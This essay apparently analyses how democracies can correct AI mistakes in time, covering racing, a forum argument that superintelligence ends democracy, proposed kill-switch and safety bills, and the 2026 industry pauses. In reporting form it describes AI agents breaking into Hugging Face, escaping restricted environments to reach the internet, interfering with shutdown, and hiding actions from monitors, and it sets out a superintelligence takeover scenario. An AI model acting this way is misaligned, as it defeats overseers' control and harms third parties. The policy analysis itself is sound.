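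Prevention also requires someone outside the project to know about the danger. The United States had independent courts and a free press when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but neither could object to weak containment in a private test they didn't know about. A secret national project like the one Aschenbrenner expected would have the same weakness, so the democracy running it would lose much of its advantage over an autocracy in the area where its advocates want it to lead.

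### How racing shortens the window

A plan for a coalition of democracies to win a decisive lead in AI may undermine the democratic correction that would make such a lead safe. To stay ahead, laboratories have to develop new systems quickly, and armies and ministries have to adopt them before anyone has used them for long. Rivals speed up in response, so dangerous abilities arrive sooner and governments come to depend on systems whose faults nobody has had time to find.

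Competition can also slow correction. Anthropic's co-founder defended the redactions in METR's study by arguing that full disclosure would show competitors how to go faster. Whether or not he was right, such secrecy means outsiders notice problems later.

Suppose a correction takes thirty months on average and the window averages twenty-four. If both have constant hazards, the chance of correction in time is 44%. If racing halves the window, the chance falls to 29%, and if secrecy also adds ten months to the correction, it falls to 23%. Racing could also reduce r, because hurried governments are less likely to pay for ways to reverse a change, such as keeping an old system running.

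Supporters of a democratic lead can answer that an authoritarian rival might race anyway. Its systems would leave everyone less time to correct mistakes, and a democracy that had slowed down alone would have less influence over what happened next. Aschenbrenner also argued that a healthy lead would give the leader time to make its systems safe. This is plausible if the leader is willing to give up some of that lead. A laboratory eighteen months ahead could spend a year on testing and still be first, but it gains no time for testing if it treats any narrowing of the gap as a defeat.

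Companies have sometimes accepted delays despite competition. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and waited seven weeks for a replacement while competing with several other laboratories. A legislature needs far longer than that to act, though seven weeks is enough to retrain a model. By September 2026, Amodei, who had proposed the coalition, was calling for a slower pace.

### Whether superintelligence would end democracy whoever builds it

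*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, an essay from an online forum, presents a more radical challenge. It argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would produce a dictatorship by default, even if a democracy built it and even if it did exactly what its controllers wanted.

1. Liberal democracy depends on a balance of power in which no single person or group can do too much damage.
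2. Whoever controls a superintelligence can defeat any opposition, including a national army.
3. Presidents, parliaments and courts can therefore no longer make the controllers obey.
4. Democracy survives only for as long as the controllers choose to tolerate it.

In the essay's scenario, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first superintelligence, and the head of the programme decides to seize power. The system defeats any troops the president sends to the data centres, and DARPA refuses if Congress orders it to hand over control. Warnings about AI-enabled coups describe a danger that safeguards might prevent, but the essay goes further and treats a takeover as the default outcome.

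If the argument is right, d and a both fall to about zero once such a system exists, and democracy loses its advantage in correcting mistakes, because the institutions meant to correct the mistake would exist only with the permission of the people who made it.

Its weakest step is the second, which assumes that one group gains control of a superintelligence while nobody else has anything comparable. Commenters on the essay replied that there might be many such systems, and that a government would probably notice an approaching monopoly and intervene. Goldstein and Salib similarly see no obvious path from AGI in liberal democracies to a single dominant institution. The evidence so far supports them, since several laboratories compete closely and open models follow the best closed ones within months. But a lead of a few months could become decisive if AI research accelerated sharply, so the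 step depends on the runaway advantage, which remains a conjecture.

One commenter offered the atomic bomb as a counterexample, because Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed it, didn't use it to take over the country. But he had no way to do so, since he would have needed aircrews, engineers and guards willing to follow him, and a bomb can't administer a government. A superintelligence might replace most of those people, so the comparison isn't very reassuring.

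The essay allows that this outcome could be avoided in two ways. Control might stay widely distributed while AI improves so gradually that no new system can overpower all the copies of the previous generation. Or the superintelligence might protect democracy by refusing orders to violate people's liberties. It would then have to resist any attempt to change this commitment, even to repair a badly designed version of it. A commenter suggested first building a system that people can correct, then asking it to design the protector. Another replied that people would still have to trust the first system with the task.

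Both solutions require preparation before superintelligence arrives. The essay suggests, for instance, that laws might force developers to open their training process to inspection and to train systems to value liberal democracy, but only if AI progresses slowly enough for legislators to pass those laws. A democracy that rushes to build superintelligence could therefore get there first but lose the institutions that made its victory seem desirable.

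### Whether a secure autocrat would govern well

If superintelligence would put somebody beyond correction anyway, it might seem to matter less who wins the race to build it. A more hopeful version of this argument is that dictators censor and imprison people largely to keep power, so a dictator whose position AI had made completely secure could ease the repression. He would also control so much wealth that making everyone comfortable would cost him almost nothing.

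The end of zero-Covid offers some support for the view that a ruler who feels safe may find it easier to change his mind. Pei argues that Xi kept the policy through most of 2022 mainly to avoid an uncontrolled outbreak before the party congress in October, which gave him a third term. China first cautiously relaxed the policy less than three weeks after the congress ended.

But Xi was also under pressure. Factories had been cutting output for months, local governments were running short of money, and people were protesting in the streets. With an automated economy and police force, a dictator might feel very little of this pressure. He would be secure enough not to need to repress people, so he would not need to listen to them either.

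Selectorate theory, which Goldstein and Salib use to defend democracy, explains the problem more precisely. Political leaders want to stay in power, so they spend money on the people whose support they need. Suppose a ruler has £1 million and can either build a clinic worth £500 to each of 10,000 inhabitants or hand out the money. If he needs only 100 supporters, he can give each of them £10,000, which they will prefer to the clinic. If he needs 5,001, he can give each only about £200, so the clinic will win them over more effectively. If he needs nobody's support, he has no political reason to do either.

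Goldstein and Salib expect elections to preserve the incentive to serve the public even if a single private company owned all the AI, because voters could elect a government that taxed or seized the company. That holds only if the government could still make the company obey, and according to the argument about superintelligence, it could not. In that case, citizens of a democracy, too, could end up depending on their rulers' goodwill.

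Some secure dictators might be generous, particularly when generosity requires little sacrifice. But their subjects could not replace a ruler who stopped being generous, or choose a successor.

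## Deciding earlier, deciding faster and slowing AI

A democracy can improve its chances of correcting a mistake about AI by making some decisions before anything goes wrong, making others faster, or getting developers to slow down. The first two shorten the correction time, while the third lengthens the window for correction, which can help just as much. American politicians and AI companies proposed versions of all three in 2026 and tried a few.

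### Triggers set in advance

A legislature can pass a law that specifies the consequence of an event before it happens. Officials then don't have to win a vote in the middle of a crisis. They only have to notice the event, apply the law and check the result.

Karen Kornbluh, a former American ambassador to the OECD, wants Congress to write rules of this kind for AI. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026), she argues that the older method of Congress passing vague laws for expert agencies to interpret was already too slow and too heavily influenced by industry. The Supreme Court has since let the president dismiss the heads of most independent agencies and told judges to stop deferring to the agencies' reading of the law. She therefore wants the statute itself to set specific duties, which unwilling officials would find harder to interpret away.

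The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) shows how fast such a rule could work. Suppose a company learns on 1 March that one of its models has interfered with an attempt to shut it down. The company must report this by 16 March. If the Secretary of Homeland Security orders a shutdown on 17 March, the company must comply as soon as practicable. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and the request is treated as refused if no answer comes. A company that ignores the order faces fines of up to $20 million a day. A company that takes in $40 billion a year, or about $110 million a day, could afford to pay for a while, though the government could also take it to court.

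The slowest step in this example is the company's report. The Hugging Face break-in lasted three days, and the act would allow a company to report such an incident nearly two weeks after it ended.

Proposals for stopping or holding back a model differ widely in what would trigger them.

| Proposal | Trigger | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Unintended behaviour that kills 10 people or costs $100 million, loss of control, interference with a shutdown, or concealment from monitors | Order the company to restrict or shut down the model |
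| FRONTIER Act | An imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A near-term risk of similar size from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control | Ask a federal judge to halt the model |
| American AI Security Act | The first release or a substantial modification of a powerful model | Test the model for up to 60 days before release |

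A trigger works only for dangers its authors foresaw, and the drafters of the Kill Switch Act missed one that was happening as they wrote. Their text is time-stamped 13 July 2026, the last day of the break-in and three days before Hugging Face disclosed it. The bill exempts structured testing. A lawyer could argue that the exemption ends once agents enter another company's computers, but a law meant to save time shouldn't require settling that question first.

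The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers more incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay from an online forum, points out that the act's definition of a critical safety incident includes any loss of control, even if nobody is harmed, but the government could act only on much larger events. Anthropic's draft has a similarly high threshold. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), no incident that the leading laboratories had recently disclosed involved widespread deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Officials wouldn't have to wait for such harm to occur, because both proposals concern future risk. But they would have to show that a small incident foreshadows a large one, and people disagree about whether small incidents do.

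Numbers in a statute can also become outdated. The FRONTIER Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it lets officials raise that threshold but not lower it. If better algorithms halve every year the computing power needed for a given ability, a developer could match a model just over the threshold two years later with a quarter of the computing power, and the law wouldn't apply to the new model.

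Broader wording lasts longer because it can cover dangers nobody has imagined yet. In September, Senate negotiators discussed a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable precautions, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). But companies, officials and judges would have to work out what "reasonable" requires, perhaps only after something had gone wrong. The duty would also give officials back the discretion that Kornbluh wants to limit.

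### Default rules for late agencies

Deadlines alone often fail, because an agency that misses one may suffer no consequences. Kornbluh wants default rules that take effect if the agency misses its deadline, and cites American law on hazardous waste. The Environmental Protection Agency had missed earlier deadlines, so in 1984 Congress set a series of dates, the last in May 1990. If the agency had not set a treatment standard for a type of waste by its date, companies could no longer bury that waste. Companies that would normally have gained from delay now needed the agency to finish on time, and it largely kept to the schedule.

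Few of the AI proposals go this far. Senator Mark Kelly's plan, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would give several agencies six months to publish a scale of AI hazards, with required safeguards for each level. It would also place federal examiners inside the leading companies. But it sets no consequence if the agencies publish the scale late.

The American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days to test a new model, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, however, developers could release the model anyway, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises another framework that would also allow release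 after a missed deadline, because the requirement would then be only as strong as the testing agency's capacity. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre has about $10 million a year, Kornbluh reports, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spends $2.1 billion on overseeing drugs.

Suppose an agency can test 12 models a year and developers submit 20. If a missed deadline means approval, eight models a year reach the public without a full test. If it means refusal, the queue grows by eight models a year, so after three years a new model waits two years. Refusal is safer if some of the models are dangerous, but patients might wait two years for a useful medical model because the agency has too few staff. The wait would also give companies a good reason to lobby for a larger agency.

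### Approval before release

Approval before release makes the company prove its model is safe, so the government doesn't have to prove it is dangerous. The United States has only a voluntary version for AI. Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026) says President Trump released Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order provides for government reviews of advanced models. Developers can give agencies access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other partners, but MeriTalk notes that the order expressly rules out mandatory licences.

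Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer want something stricter. By Kornbluh's account, their bill would have government-assigned testers check models before release or broad internal use. Checks before internal use matter because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before their newest model had any customers. So far there is little to check Kornbluh's account against. The sponsors published an outline on 19 November and were still asking for comments on the text of the bill, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

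Such reviews would have to be much faster than those for medicines. The FDA's standard target for reviewing a new drug is about ten months. If AI systems' time horizons double every four months, they grow almost sixfold in ten, so a regulator that took that long would approve a model its developer had already surpassed. If the rule covered only public release, the developer could meanwhile use newer models to build their successors.

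Deciding early can also mean passing a law before the profession needed to carry it out exists. In July, the governor of Illinois signed a law requiring the largest AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. An opinion writer observes in The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026) that nobody yet licenses or trains such auditors. Accounting firms know how to audit a company but not how to assess a model, while specialists in testing models often have research ties to the developers. The law may create this profession, as American securities laws did for financial auditing in the 1930s, but the first audits could be poor.

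A trigger or an approval rule also has to become law before it can save time. Congress had passed none of these federal proposals by the end of November, and Trump has said that existing powers are enough.

### Emergency powers

Emergency powers let the executive act first and leave courts and legislators to review its decisions afterwards. The Trump administration improvised such a power in June when it imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, after concluding that their safeguards could not prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. Representative Ted Lieu calls export controls a "blunt trade instrument". In *AI already too powerful*, he says officials had no defined thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. The Institute for Law & AI says the powers were legally questionable and the company had no due process.

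The Kill Switch Act would fill some of these gaps. Homeland Security would have to consider smaller measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or returning users to an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. A hospital that relies on a model to schedule operations, for instance, needs warning and a backup.

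The political theorist William Scheuerman's *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004) gives the best-known warning about this approach. In the classic liberal theory of divided government, legislatures make general rules for the future and need time to debate them, courts judge past events, and the executive deals with the present. Scheuerman argued that when economic and social life speeds up, legislatures look slow and their laws soon become outdated, so they pass vaguer laws and give the executive more discretion. Each step may be sensible, but together they move power to the executive, which debates less than the other branches.

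The Kill Switch Act fits his description quite well. Congress would vote once. After that, the Secretary would update by rule which companies and systems the law covers, decide whether an incident had occurred and choose the response, and Congress would receive a report. The Secretary "may" issue an order but doesn't have to, so an administration that opposed regulation could ignore a real emergency. An administration that wanted to punish a company could exaggerate a small incident, and the company would have to obey the order while it appealed.

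Emergency powers also tend to outlast emergencies. A 1976 law let the US Congress end a national emergency by a simple majority of both chambers. After a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, Congress changed the procedure so that the president can veto the decision. In 2019 both chambers voted to end an emergency President Trump declared at the Mexican border, and he vetoed their resolution. The emergency President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force in 2025.

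Automatic expiry could help here too. The Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for an order. If every order lapsed after, say, 30 days unless a court or Congress renewed it, the executive could still act overnight, but its opponents wouldn't need a majority to undo a mistake.

### Using AI to draft and consult

AI might also help legislatures work faster. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters. The councillor who proposed it revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written the text in seconds. But drafting is seldom the step that delays a law. The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that it expected AI to make its lawmaking 70% faster, and it can hope for such a gain partly because its laws don't need the consent of an elected parliament.

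Reading the public's comments takes longer, and AI has saved more time on this step. In 2025 British officials used an AI tool called Consult to sort more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. The sorting took about two hours, and experts then spent about 22 hours checking it. But people still needed weeks to write the responses, and ministers still had to decide what to do about them.

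Helping people agree is harder. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, studied this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, October 2024). They named their AI system the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who holds that political decisions are legitimate when they could win agreement in a free and reasoned discussion among equals.

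Participants in small groups wrote their opinions on questions such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted many group statements from these opinions. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system treated the predicted rankings as votes to choose the best ones. The members then criticised the leading statement, and the system revised it in response.

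A total of 5,734 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them clearer and less biased. Agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points on average, and an online citizens' assembly chosen to represent the British population produced similar results. Tessler and colleagues also found that the revised statements gave weight to the minority's criticisms, so the system did more than repeat the majority's opinion.

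A preference of 56% to 44% is a modest advantage, especially since the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. The system also did not check facts, so a group could agree on a false statement. And the participants only had to approve some wording, whereas legislators have to decide who pays. Acceptable wording was not enough to pass the data-centre bill, which won 417 votes in the House but died in the Senate in September.

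Governments have since used related tools with far more people. In early 2025 Bowling Green, Kentucky, invited residents to propose and vote on ideas for the city's next 25 years. In about a month, nearly 7,900 of them cast more than a million votes on some 4,000 ideas, and AI software from Google sorted the results into topics and points of agreement. This helps show what residents want, but officials then took the usual time to decide which ideas to adopt.

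### Representatives that act at the speed of AI

A more radical proposal, made by the physicist César Hidalgo in 2018, is to give every citizen a software agent that learns the citizen's views and votes on each bill on their behalf. Such agents could also respond as quickly as AI systems act. If a dangerous system began to spread through a country's banks at three in the morning, millions of agents could vote on whether to disconnect it before most of their owners were awake.

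The agents would make mistakes, and mistakes that favour one side could reverse the result. Suppose 52% of citizens would want the system disconnected and 48% would not. If the agents misread a random tenth of the people on each side, they report 51.6% in favour of disconnecting it, and the majority still wins. But suppose they misread a tenth of the supporters and only 2% of the opponents, perhaps because the company that trained them prefers to keep systems running. They then report 47.8% in favour, and the majority loses. Adding more citizens doesn't help, because all their agents share the same bias.

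If millions of agents voted in a second and nobody could follow the decision, the public may not have made it. The councillors in Porto Alegre did not know who wrote their ordinance, but it was short and they could read it before they voted, so the decision was theirs in a way that the agents' decision would not be the public's.

A decision can be democratic even if most people don't follow how it was made. Few voters understand how a central bank sets interest rates, yet they can judge the results, and a parliament can change the bank's mandate. This kind of delegation depends on being able to review a decision afterwards and change course, and review does little good if the decision was irreversible. It would therefore make sense to let fast procedures, human or automated, stop something for a limited time, and leave permanent decisions to slower procedures. Even a temporary stop needs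 care, since disconnecting a bank or a hospital can do permanent harm within hours.

### The pauses of 2026

If institutions can't move fast enough, developers could give them more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei asked for an extra year or two. He proposed that laboratories let outside evaluators work inside them, coordinate the pace of progress across the industry, and support international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Employees of AI companies also called for a slower pace in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

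By then OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some of their work, and OpenAI did so again later that month.

| Pause | What it covered | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments; it also halted outside cyber evaluations | Several weeks for the training environments |
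| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their internal use with tools | 11 days |

The details of the August pauses come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Neither company stopped all its research, and both kept serving customers.

OpenAI's September pause was the broadest. It followed an incident in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The public learned of the pause on 25 September. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, so it must have stopped around 20 September. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them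 escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training.

This correction was real and fast, but outsiders knew little about it. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed 22 days earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system in an earlier review. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

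Pauses of this length help a company repair its own systems but hardly help a legislature. If a correction takes exactly thirty months and the window averages twelve, the chance of success is 8%. If a slowdown at the start kept the window from closing while lawmakers went on working, eleven days would add about a quarter of a percentage point, one year would raise the chance to 22%, and two years would raise it to 61%. These estimates are optimistic about slowdowns, because they leave out any risk from existing models in the meantime and the possibility that lawmakers relax once the pressure is off.

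### A legal ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a pause that companies can't end by themselves. On 23 September they presented a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need the department's approval before deploying their systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Several employees of AI companies support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI.

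Like the hazardous-waste rule, the pause gives companies that want to resume a strong reason to help the department finish the rules. But it has no fixed end, so a president who opposed AI could prolong it by never issuing them. A president who favoured AI could issue weak rules quickly.

The bill's definitions would cause trouble sooner. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans or modify their own functions. Crowell & Moring list accelerating AI research and entering secured systems without permission among the bill's criteria for superintelligence itself. METR has already found AI accelerating AI research at Anthropic, and OpenAI's agents have entered secured systems at Hugging Face without permission. Depending on how the criteria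 combine, the bill might ban models that millions of people use today. Supporters may welcome that, but it would be a much larger step than banning a technology that nobody has built.

The bill has little chance of passing soon. Even Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who praised its sponsors, preferred what he called a more measured approach.

### Rivals that keep going

A company that slows down alone may lose its lead. Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company still paused at times that summer, which delayed it by only weeks. A year-long pause would be harder, particularly for a company with new shareholders. Anthropic's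 chief executive called for slower progress while the company's models were still improving at their faster rate.

If every leading company slowed down together, none would fall behind the others. But competitors that agree to hold back products risk breaking antitrust law, and Senator Josh Hawley has rejected an exemption for AI companies. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* quotes his objection to "them colluding any further". His suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to slow down could also protect the largest companies from newcomers. A law could avoid the problem by setting the pace itself, but passing it would bring back the delays of legislation.

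In the White House accord of 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, outside auditors and board committees on safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, and its main commitments concern oversight rather than the pace of AI development. He has also called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*.

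His main argument against slowing down is competition with China. In September he told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins, Roll Call reported. The concern is serious because the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by about four months on average. If the closed laboratories stopped for a year while open-weight developers kept their pace, the open-weight models would end up about eight months ahead.

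The followers might not keep their pace during a pause, though. Kornbluh writes that Chinese laboratories have used tens of thousands of fake accounts to copy American models. The more they depend on copying, the more a pause by the leaders would slow them too, and better security would slow them further. Nobody knows how much of their progress comes from copying, so they might end up eight months ahead or barely ahead.

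Sanders's answer is a treaty, which he compares to the nuclear agreement between Reagan and Gorbachev. His bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on an international ban. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry oppose a mandatory American pause without such an agreement. Trump's position makes an agreement unlikely for now. Kornbluh reports that Trump said on a visit to China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology.

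A treaty would also need a way to detect cheating. In the 1980s inspectors could count missiles and watch factories. Inspectors today could find a large data centre just as easily, but they couldn't tell from outside whether its chips were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Both sides would have to admit inspectors or install monitoring equipment, and each would worry about espionage. The evaluators that Amodei wants inside American laboratories could test some of these methods first, for example by confirming when a company has stopped or restarted a training run.
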